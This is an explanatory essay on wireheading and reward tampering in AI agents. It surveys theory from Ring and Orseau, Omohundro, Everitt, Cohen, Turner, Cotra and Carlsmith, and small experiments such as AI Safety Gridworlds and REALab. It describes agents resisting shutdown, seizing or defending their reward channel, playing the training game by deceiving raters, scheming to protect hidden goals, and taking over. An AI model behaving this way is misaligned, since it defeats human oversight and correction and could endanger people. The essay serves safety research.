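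### Why the agent would guard its reward

Nothing can interrupt the agent in Ring and Orseau's first model. Once it has set the box to 1, everything it might do in the outside world brings the same total reward, so it has no reason to do anything else. This is the closest the theory comes to predicting passivity, and it requires that nobody can switch the agent off.

Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance at each step that people switch the agent off. It will last 20 steps on average, so if it receives a reward of 1 per step, it can expect a total of 20. Halving the risk to 2.5% would raise that to 40. Reducing the risk would be worthwhile even if it took 13 steps without reward at the old level of risk. Running longer brings more reward, so the agent has a reason to reduce the risk even without a fear of death or a survival instinct.

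An agent that doesn't tamper with its reward also has a motive to avoid being switched off. If it earns 0.7 a step, halving the risk of shutdown raises its expected total from 14 to 28. But tampering probably makes the conflict between the agent and people worse, because people have more reason to switch off an agent that has stopped doing its task. The agent also has less reason to keep them happy, since its reward no longer depends on them.

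Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in a second model, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In the case they analysed, the only alternative to the agent's original program is a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact. If it fully understands its environment, it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

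"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares using the delusion box to taking drugs, except that the agent can still reason and perceive its surroundings. It needs to falsify only the reward and can leave all its other observations unchanged.

These results support the prediction that an agent will defend its source of reward, but they don't establish how. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for an agent to reach safety, so attacking people is only one possibility.

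### The chess robot that refuses

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. Omohundro gave a short version of the argument in a talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a chess-playing robot that would refuse to inflate its own count of wins.

The robot refuses because its goal is to win games. If its goal were to make its win counter as high as possible, it could skip the chess and increase the counter directly, which Omohundro compares to a rat pressing the lever. The earlier figures show the difference, if the robot wins 0.7 games a step and plans for ten steps:

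| Robot's goal | Score for playing chess | Score for rigging the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest count | 7 | 9 |
| Most games won | 7 | 0 |

Both robots understand the situation equally well, but they make opposite choices because they judge the same future by different standards. Ring and Orseau's result supports the prediction that a reward maximiser will seize its reward channel. It doesn't contradict Omohundro's result, which supports the prediction that an agent with goals about the world will refuse to tamper.

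Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents will avoid wireheading because they are either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals, though he calls this speculative. The second reason applies only if those goals are about something other than reward, since a smart agent that wants high reward will be better at tampering with its reward signal.

Omohundro applied the same reasoning to goals in general. An agent that loves books would resist acquiring a goal of burning them, much as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

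- An agent's goal might refer to itself. For example, it might want the goal stored in its memory to be blank.
- Storing the goal might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.
- An agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to others, because this would deter them from attacking it.

An agent that refuses to tamper with its reward can still be dangerous. Omohundro expected the chess robot to act like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while switched off. His argument therefore also supports the prediction that agents will defend themselves against people, although this robot would be protecting its ability to play chess rather than its reward.

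### What counts as a goal about the world?

Giving an agent a goal about the world is harder than it sounds, because everything it learns about the world comes through its observations. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that receives no reward and tries to reach a goal as soon as possible. This agent uses the delusion box too, because they defined its goal in terms of what it observes.

The value of success halves with every step this agent takes to reach its goal. Suppose it would need ten steps to do the task, but only three to use a box that shows it a convincing fake of success. The fake would be worth 128 times as much because it would come seven steps sooner, so the agent would choose the box even if it thought the chance that the box existed was just over 1 in 128.

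Another of their agents tries to predict its next observation, and uses the box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids regular use of the box, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. That seems too generous, since an agent can seek knowledge about the world without trying to do what people want.

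Hibbard instead proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent puts a picture of a finished job in front of its camera, its model should still include the unfinished job behind the picture. This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

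### Treating reward as evidence

Someone still has to write down the goal of Hibbard's agent, which is difficult if the goal is something vague like making people happy. Reward is more convenient because people can give it when they are satisfied, without having to define what satisfies them. Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to combine the two approaches in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent tries to bring about what people value and treats reward as evidence of what that is.

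This change isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent thinks an outcome is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If it brings the outcome about without tampering with its sensor, it expects to see a reward of 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If it also rigs the sensor to read 1, it is sure to see a 1. Because it assumes the rewards it sees are accurate, it will then conclude that the outcome is worth 1, so rigging looks better. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

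Everitt and Hutter solved this by restricting the agent's actions. For each action, the agent predicts what its sensor will read and what the reward should be, given its beliefs about what people value. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. In the example, a rigged sensor will always read 1 but should read 1 only half the time, so the agent may not rig it. They proved that the agent then compares its remaining actions only by their outcomes, not by the sensor reading.

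They illustrate the rule with the example of checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

With this method, designers don't need to list every action that counts as tampering. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this. The result supports the prediction that some agents will refuse to tamper, but this one refuses because of a rule about its actions, without which it would tamper like any other reward maximiser.

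### Rewriting the reward, or fooling it

Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to find where a motive to tamper comes from. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. However capable an agent is, it can have a motive to influence something for the sake of reward only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Even then, it may not have the motive, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

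Designers want the agent to earn reward by affecting the state of the world. But the agent may also be able to increase its reward by changing the reward function or the sensors that supply the function's input. Preventing one of these does not prevent the other.

To study changes to the reward function, Everitt and colleagues modified their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward function now starts with a mistake, so it pays for rocks and not diamonds. A user in the grid will correct it if the agent visits, while two special squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. What the agent does depends on how it plans:

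| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, but ignores how a change would alter its later actions | Leaves the special squares alone, accepts correction and collects diamonds |
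| Treats the user as a source of information about its true goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is a simple example of Omohundro's argument. It does not tamper with its reward, but it also keeps the user from correcting a mistaken goal. The agent that accepts correction plans as if its present goal will control all its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent a change.

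That result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. For example, if others could read the reward function, the agent might benefit from changing it to convince them that it would cooperate. The condition also fails in Omohundro's exception for revenge.

None of these plans protects the sensors. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Judging the future by its present reward function doesn't help, because that function rewards the pictures too. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, blocking the view makes navigation harder, which deters it from tampering. This deterrent disappears when the reward function uses a separate camera.

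Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent for what it believes about the diamonds rather than for what the camera shows. An agent that has taped up a picture presumably knows there is no diamond behind it. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could get reward for beliefs that the function misinterprets.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen objects that this remedy is unworkable in general because someone would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world. Everitt and colleagues require less than that, since their agent can learn its model. But a reward function that can reliably read a learned model is still a demanding requirement.

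### Cohen's argument, assumption by assumption

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward and leave no resources for people to survive on. Their agent discovers how to tamper with its reward by experiment, whereas Ring and Orseau's starts with a box that it already knows how to use.

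"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses the example of a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's past rewards could have matched either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. The agent can test these explanations by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When its reward matches the number on the paper, it learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, whatever the box displays. The example also appears in an article in The Conversation.

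The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen defends in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Cohen's argument first assumes that the agent can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can. Critics reply that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must play a series of new video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the early attempts to work out what earns points. The example shows that such an agent would need to study where its reward comes from, but it doesn't quite show that the agent would want reward by any route, since a human player can study the scoring just as carefully without wanting to hack the scoreboard.

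The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, and the experiment must sacrifice little reward. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that only the camera matters. Honest work yields a reward of 0.7 a step. The test takes one step and yields no reward, but if the camera explanation is right, the agent can then collect 1 a step. Over 100 steps, testing brings an expected total of 72.3, against 70 for never testing. Over ten steps, it brings 6.6 against 7, so a short-sighted agent would not test.

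Cohen has identified other exceptions to these two assumptions. He designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't plan the way the argument requires, and he thinks keeping an agent close to imitating people might also work. An agent that no longer receives any reward signal can't run the test. Cohen expects it would hedge by holding a "1" in front of the camera while also trying to improve the world.

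The agent must also not start with a strong bias against the camera explanation. Cohen accepts that a program that has only ever played chess probably would have this bias, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. He thinks agents doing useful work in the real world will need to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera explanation will add little complexity.

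In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interviewer suggested showing the agent examples of the paper trick during training and marking them as not counting. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe that reward follows the camera except when someone marks an example. But he acknowledged that enough such complications might make that belief too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to study this. This approach may be one of the more promising solutions because it would not require a short-sighted agent.

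The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including seizing power. This seems weak as a general rule, since failing to prove something impossible is not much evidence that it is possible. Cohen makes an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator, where any threat to the seal ends the agent's task.

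The other assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for control. The interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen is imagining an agent far more capable than those groups, which makes the assumption more plausible but leaves open when such an agent might exist. He also doubts that other AIs could guard it. If they too would seize their reward given the chance, the agent could offer them all maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. The argument doesn't cover guards that aren't reward maximisers.

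The interviewer also asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory to show the maximum reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so it would also need to take control. Even then it would keep building defences, because it could always make its reward slightly safer from people, asteroids or cosmic rays. It would still receive a reward of 1 from the rigged channel while it did this, so the extra effort wouldn't reduce its reward. Cohen and his colleagues expect it to seek all the usable energy on Earth for this purpose.

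The full conclusion therefore requires a much more literal maximiser than the prediction of tampering does. In the first example, any agent that cared moderately about the next ten rewards would rig its reward channel. Only an agent that cared about tiny improvements in its chances, and about little else, would compete with people for every last bit of energy.

If Cohen is right, his argument supports the predictions that an agent will seize its reward, neglect everything else and defend itself against people, and it counts against the prediction that the agent will become passive. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that violates any one of its assumptions. But Cohen gives at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the argument would happen to violate one, and he says that figure is deliberately optimistic. In The Conversation, he and his colleagues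 suggest a possible ban on agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

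## Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

The delusion box, the rigged counter and the paper in front of the camera all tempt an agent that is already trying to get reward. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training on reward doesn't generally produce such agents. He had believed the opposite while writing his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, and people still argue about the essay.

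Turner starts from the fact that reward can change a policy that does not represent, predict or pursue the reward value. Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner separates three claims: that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't mainly try to maximise their reward signal. The first follows from the mathematics of training. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is a prediction about what training will produce.

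### A lever the agent never pulls

Take the simple learner from the earlier press-or-wait example and give it three actions, with the same rule for updating its preference scores. It can work, which pays 1, wait, which pays nothing, or pull a lever that pays 10. Suppose the agent happens to work three times in a row:

| Rewarded turns of work | Chance of working | Chance of waiting | Chance of pulling the lever |
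|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The lever's reward of 10 does not enter this calculation, and a reward of a million would give the same figures, because training can use only the rewards that the agent has received. The agent becomes less likely to pull the lever because it has become more likely to work.

But if the agent pulls the lever by accident on its fourth turn, the chance that it pulls it again jumps from 10% to over 99.9%. The argument therefore applies only to agents that never stumble on the lever, and whether an agent does so depends on how hard the lever is to find. Olds and Milner deliberately made their lever easy to press by accident. Rewriting a reward file, however, might take six particular commands in a row. If a program had a 1 in 100 chance of trying each one at the right moment, it would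 succeed by luck about once in a trillion attempts.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, including reward from any levers. But if the learner has to discover rewards by acting, these theorems generally assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner pointed out that a real machine that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself.

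Even an agent that has pulled the lever hasn't necessarily come to want reward. It may pull out of habit, or because it wants the lever to be down. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing. If the robot later learns about the button, training has given it no reason to press it. A robot that cares about tidiness even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might make it care about buttons instead. This applies the argument about Gandhi's pill to goals that come from training.

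### The person who declines heroin

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, notes in *Reward button alignment* (2025) that people get addicted to drugs by trying them, not by learning that they exist. A person can know what heroin does and still turn it down. This fits Turner's argument well, because knowing that something would be intensely rewarding doesn't automatically make a person want it strongly.

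But people also refuse heroin because it could ruin their health, get them fired or kill them. One reply to Turner's later essay argues that most people who avoid drugs do so because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many would try a reliable wire in the brain. A fairer comparison would be a harmless drug that was free for life. Some people would probably still refuse it, though surely fewer than refuse heroin. Turner himself thinks that some people value reward for its own sake, and that intelligent machines may acquire a similar desire that is weaker than their other goals.

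### The goal that training scores and the goal it produces

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the base objective, which training uses to score a system, from the mesa-objective, which the trained system may pursue. The two can differ in ordinary ways. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

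Hubinger and colleagues also described a hypothetical robot, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) discusses in *Scheming AIs*. The trainers want the robot to go to A, but its own long-term goal is to reach B. It expects the trainers to change its goal if it goes to B during training, so it goes to A in both training episodes and to B in all three episodes after training. It earns full reward in training, but it cares about reward only as a way to protect its goal.

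Many different goals can produce the same training scores. Carlsmith's example is a program that earns reward for collecting gold coins, in a world where coins are the only round gold things it sees:

| What the program wants | What it does in training | What it would do if it could edit its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | Collects coins | Leave it alone, unless editing brings more coins |
| Round gold things | Collects coins | Leave it alone, unless editing brings more round gold things |
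| High reward | Collects coins | Edit it |
| Power later, for some other purpose | Collects coins | Edit it only if that helps it gain power |

Turner argued that selecting for high reward in training does not have to produce agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes without producing animals that want to spread their genes. A commenter on his later essay added that nobody expects people to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes.

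The comparison with evolution shows that selection for something need not produce a desire for it, but it doesn't show that such a desire is unlikely in a machine. Our ancestors had no concept of genes that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas a modern language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

### When would an agent go after its reward?

Byrnes accepts much of Turner's argument but thinks it would be easy to make some machines want a reward button. His account concerns agents that plan, and he believes people are such agents. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that all human desires come directly or indirectly from innate rewards, which the brain computes mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

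In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes describes such an agent as having two parts. One part models the world and picks the available plan it rates most desirable. The other is a simple process that compares how desirable something seemed with the reward that followed. If the agent valued an outcome at 10 and the reward turned out to be −5, the process lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Because the agent can't look up the reward for things it hasn't tried, its plans follow its existing desires, which may not match what would bring the most reward.

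Such an agent could come to desire the reward signal itself if it has a concept of the signal and the updating process gives that concept some of the credit. Byrnes gives two reasons why this might not happen. First, credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and the signal comes slightly too late. Second, the first idea that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit. For example, a child learns that sweets are nice, and years later learns that sweets set off certain signals in the brain. By then the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals attractive. Byrnes compares this to blocking in animals.

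He expects that agents like this may well want reward to some extent, but will also want other things. Most people similarly want to feel good, among other things.

*Reward button alignment* explains how to produce a much stronger desire. The trainers first let the machine learn a lot about the world, and remove or weaken its other sources of reward. Then they let it watch them press a button that delivers reward a few times. The press is obvious and always comes just before the reward, so the machine credits the press for the reward. Telling the machine about the button wouldn't be enough, but a few presses should be, just as one delicious meal is enough to send a person back to a restaurant, even if they have to book and work out a new bus route.

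Byrnes thinks a machine like this would work hard for its owner for a while. The owner could promise to press the button a year after the machine had earned a billion dollars, and use the year to check for crimes. But the machine would rather control the button itself, and if it could, it would probably wipe out most or all of humanity to prevent interference. Byrnes calls the plan "terrible". If he is right, a machine that has experienced its button in this way will try to seize and defend it, but one that has only heard of the button may not.

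A commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, as Portenoy's patient seems to have done. Byrnes replied that this conflict arises because people have many other desires, which his method removes first. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on an unusual kind of training. A machine with several strong sources of reward might be as conflicted as the patient.

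Another critic doubted that the machine would keep wanting the button. A simple machine might be satisfied with a video of someone pressing it, a smarter one would want a real press, and a still smarter one would notice the wire behind the wall. Byrnes answered that noticing the wire isn't enough to make the machine want to short it. Until the machine has tried that, it judges the plan by its present desires, and the plan would destroy the button it values most. If it did short the wire once, it would probably want to do so again.

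### When aiming at reward scores best

Turner's argument is strongest for a robot that knows little about its training. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) considers a system, called Alex, that understands its training very well. Alex does research on a computer, and much of its reward comes from people's ratings of its work. Cotra expects Alex to know that people are training it as plainly as it knows that dropped objects fall. It would also know what its raters like, as an English student might know how a professor's politics affect grades.

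Cotra argues that training would then favour "playing the training game", which means that Alex deliberately makes its behaviour look good to the raters even when this conflicts with what they intended. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

Suppose raters are wrong about 5 of 100 questions. An honest system earns 95 points, while one that tells the raters what they already believe earns 100. If the trainers find and correct all five mistakes, both systems earn 100, so honesty can at best tie. Cotra doubts that trainers could find every mistake, because Alex would understand many things that they don't.

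This is a good argument that training will reward some dishonesty, but it is weaker as an argument about motives. A system could earn the extra five points through separate habits, such as agreeing with raters about astronomy, without any general aim of getting reward. Cotra thinks the best strategy would be to keep looking for such opportunities, which a system with only separate habits wouldn't do, but training doesn't always produce the best strategy.

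Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of system that play the training game. A terminal training-gamer wants reward for its own sake, like an employee who loves good performance reviews. An instrumental training-gamer wants reward as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise. Hubinger's robot is the second kind. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that training produces a system that seeks reward during training as a route to power, assuming that the system has goals and understands its situation.

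He also explains why reward might be an easy goal to learn. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up a millionth of the model's capacity. A capable model will need some understanding of how people reward it anyway, so training only has to connect that understanding to what the model pursues. But the model will also understand the task its designers intended, so reward is not obviously an easier goal to learn than the task itself.

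### Agents that plan for reward

Turner limited his 2022 argument mainly to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. He accepted that AIXI would pursue its reward, but didn't think real systems were becoming more like AIXI. Critics replied that capable agents plan, so he had left out the agents that matter most. They added that a network trained by a simple method may learn to plan.

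An agent that picks whichever plan it expects to bring the most reward pursues reward by design. But some planning agents only appear to work this way. Suppose a robot has learned from experience that a clean room is worth 1. It has never edited its reward, but it knows from its manual that editing it would make the computer record a reward of 1,000.

- If it chooses plans by the number it expects the computer to record, it will edit its reward.
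- If it scores imagined futures with the estimates it has learned from experience, a dirty room with an edited reward still scores about 0, so it will clean.

Both robots predict the same events, and both would have earned the same reward in training. Byrnes's agents and Omohundro's chess robot resemble the second robot. To refute Turner, his critics therefore need to show that training produces planners of the first kind, not only that capable agents plan.

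### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

One of Turner's arguments in 2022 was that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He withdraws this argument in his later essay because language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. They have also been trained on many stories about machines that seek reward, and may come to imitate those machines. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself.

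He has set out what would prove him wrong. After ordinary training, a system would have to leave its task undone when doing so earned more reward than finishing it. It would have to do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Exploiting a badly written test wouldn't count.

Others think training on many kinds of task favours reward-seeking. A comment on *Physics of RL* explains that training can strengthen a motive wherever it is useful. If training is divided equally among 50 kinds of task, a motive that helps only in mazes is useful in 2% of episodes, while an interest in scoring well could be useful in all of them. Thinking about reward might also lead a system to discover better strategies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a system with this goal doesn't need to work out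 how high scores would serve some other purpose.

These arguments also apply to goals other than reward, since "do what the user asked" is also simple and relevant to every task. Training would favour reward over this goal only where the two would lead the agent to act differently, as in Cotra's five questions. The *Fitness-Seekers* essay itself says that the same assumptions make several related goals plausible.

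In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat the dispute as one between rival hypotheses. A powerful AI might pursue reward, follow a mixture of learned patterns that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and any of these could produce behaviour that scores well in training. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* also lists reward and things that merely accompany it as separate possible goals. Experiments have begun to test the hypothesis that AIs pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues found that a model sided with its grader more as training went on.

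Some of the disagreement is about what "wants reward" means. One commenter on Turner's later essay uses it to mean that an AI does whatever would make an untampered reward function give a higher score. Such an AI might cheat on a test, but it would have no reason to overwrite the stored result. Only an AI that wants the number itself fits the prediction that agents will take control of their reward channel.

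### Does a program enjoy its reward?

In animals, researchers can separate the learning signal from both "wanting" and "liking". In a program, reward only needs to serve as the learning signal. The trained program may also behave as if it "wants" something, but that could be a tidy room rather than reward. Nothing in the learning rule corresponds to "liking". Byrnes writes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even in people, feelings of pleasure probably have a complicated relationship with the signal that drives learning.

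The reward number is hard to treat as a measure of pleasure, because programs that receive different rewards can learn the same way. Suppose one program gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, while another gets 0 for success and −1 for failure. Both succeed half the time, and both subtract their average reward before learning, as many practical programs do. Success then counts as +0.5 and failure as −0.5 in both, so they learn identically. If positive rewards felt good and negative ones felt bad, the first program would never suffer and the second would never enjoy anything, even though they behaved the same way.

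Perhaps a program could instead feel the prediction error, which is the same in both cases. But the error's closest known counterpart in animals is the dopamine signal, and the experiments on monkeys and rats showed that this signal is a poor measure of pleasure.

The comparison with animals also fails on timing. Dopamine affects what an animal does in the moment, as well as what it learns. In the basic policy-gradient method, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network afterwards, and the network need not receive the reward as an input. After training, the network can keep working with no reward at all, whereas Olds's first rat stopped after seven unrewarded presses. A program that keeps learning while in use, or that receives its reward as part of what it observes, would be more like an animal in this respect.

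Researchers have no equivalent of the taste reactivity test for programs, and asking a language model whether it enjoys reward is unreliable. Carlsmith quotes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. The model could answer with an enthusiastic yes, or it could say that it wants many things in some sense but isn't sure this is what humans mean by wanting. Raters would probably prefer the first answer even if the second were truer, so training would teach the model to give it. Training could likewise teach a model to say that it enjoys reward.

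This doesn't prove that programs feel nothing, because feelings might depend on something other than the reward number. Byrnes thinks a machine that worked like a human brain would have a fairly clear claim to consciousness. In *Reward button alignment*, he worries that using the button on such a machine would be like getting a person addicted to a drug and then offering it only in return for obedience. He wonders whether the machine could want the button pressed without feeling anxious when nobody presses it. His concern is reasonable for a machine that closely resembles a brain, but a program can learn from reward without resembling one.

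## What have small learning agents done when they could reach their reward?

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

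This was reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the game counted each hit correctly and passed on the right number. DeepMind (2020) describes the failure as a side effect of reward shaping, in which designers give small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here, those rewards made circling the best strategy.

To watch a program tamper with its reward, experimenters had to build environments that included the channel delivering that reward. These environments were tiny, but the experimenters knew exactly where the channel was and could tell when an agent interfered with it.

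### A tile that pays the maximum

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs simplified versions of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶.

The agent plans six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that it "loses interest in doing anything useful", because every action now brings the same reward.

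The agent headed for the blue tile before ever stepping on it, so its model of the maze must already have included what the tile does. Aslanides also tested a learner without a model, which usually repeated what had worked but moved at random one time in 20. In a similar maze, it rarely found even the ordinary dispenser within 200 steps.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the software and classified wireheading by which part of the system the agent changes:

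| What the agent changes | Result | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward reads the maximum | Yes |
| Reward function | Every situation counts as worth the maximum | Yes |
| Observation | The agent sees reward dispensers everywhere | Yes |
| Observation function | The sensors turn any place into a dispenser | Yes |
| Belief | Memory holds whichever belief pays most | No |
| Belief updating | All evidence supports that belief | No |

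The agents used all four kinds of tile that the researchers tested. They sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but tampered consistently once they planned far enough ahead.

The cases in the two untested rows may be a problem for Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent according to its model of the world. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing the room is tidy gains nothing by blocking its camera, but it might edit the belief. Majha and colleagues weren't sure whether an agent that updates its beliefs properly would have a reason to edit them.

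### Buckets and whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested whether ordinary learners would discover such shortcuts by trial and error. In one grid, the agent waters tomato plants by walking on them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent walks into a cell with a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered. The bucket is a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

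Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of learner, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket and neglected the plants. Neither had the information to identify this as cheating. As Leike and colleagues point out, a sprinkler that watered every plant at once would have looked the same to the agent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since adapted the tomato task into text for language models.

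In another grid, the agent can collect a gold coin worth 50, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink whisky worth 5, but then 90% of its moves become random. Rainbow learned to drink. Its learning rule assumes the agent will be able to follow the best route, so it counted the whisky as 5 extra points and ignored the effect of the random moves. When the researchers changed the rule so that Rainbow learned from the moves it would really make, it walked around the whisky. Two agents with the same reward can therefore treat a harmful temptation differently because of how they learn.

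### A drug in Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir looked for something like addiction in programs learning to play the video game Snake. The snake grows by one unit whenever it eats a seed, and dies if it hits a wall or its own tail. The researchers added a "drug" seed that gives k times the normal reward but lengthens the snake by u units, making the rest of the game harder.

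They derived two conditions that together should produce a drug habit:

- k is smaller than u, so that a diet of drug seeds fills the board for less total reward.
- (k − 1)/γ is larger than the number of free cells at the start.

The board had 64 cells and the snake began with four units, which left 60 cells free. With γ at 0.9, k would have to be above 55.

The researchers compared a drug that did nothing with two that gave extra reward, one with k = 1.5 and u = 4, the other with k = 6 and u = 8. They wrote that the second rewarding drug met both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only about 5.6, far below 60, so their experiment doesn't test the conditions they derived. Snakes given either rewarding drug scored worse than those whose drug did nothing. They ate slightly more drug than healthy seeds, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspected that the programs had got stuck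 in mediocre strategies, which more exploration could have fixed.

Even a snake that met both conditions would not be much like an addict. The drug seed would immediately give it more reward than the discounted value of filling the whole board with healthy seeds, so eating the drug would be the right choice by the program's own reward. In Redish's model, which gave the researchers their idea, a drug produces an error that no prediction can cancel. But the drug seed gives a fixed reward that the program can learn to predict, so its value levels off. Eating it is also an ordinary move in the game and doesn't involve the reward channel.

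### Reward stored in blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put an agent's reward channel inside the three-dimensional world where it collects apples. The world stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

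In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), an ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The paper compares this learner with agents that learned in other ways. It counts an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever wrong by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
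|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Reward it could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |
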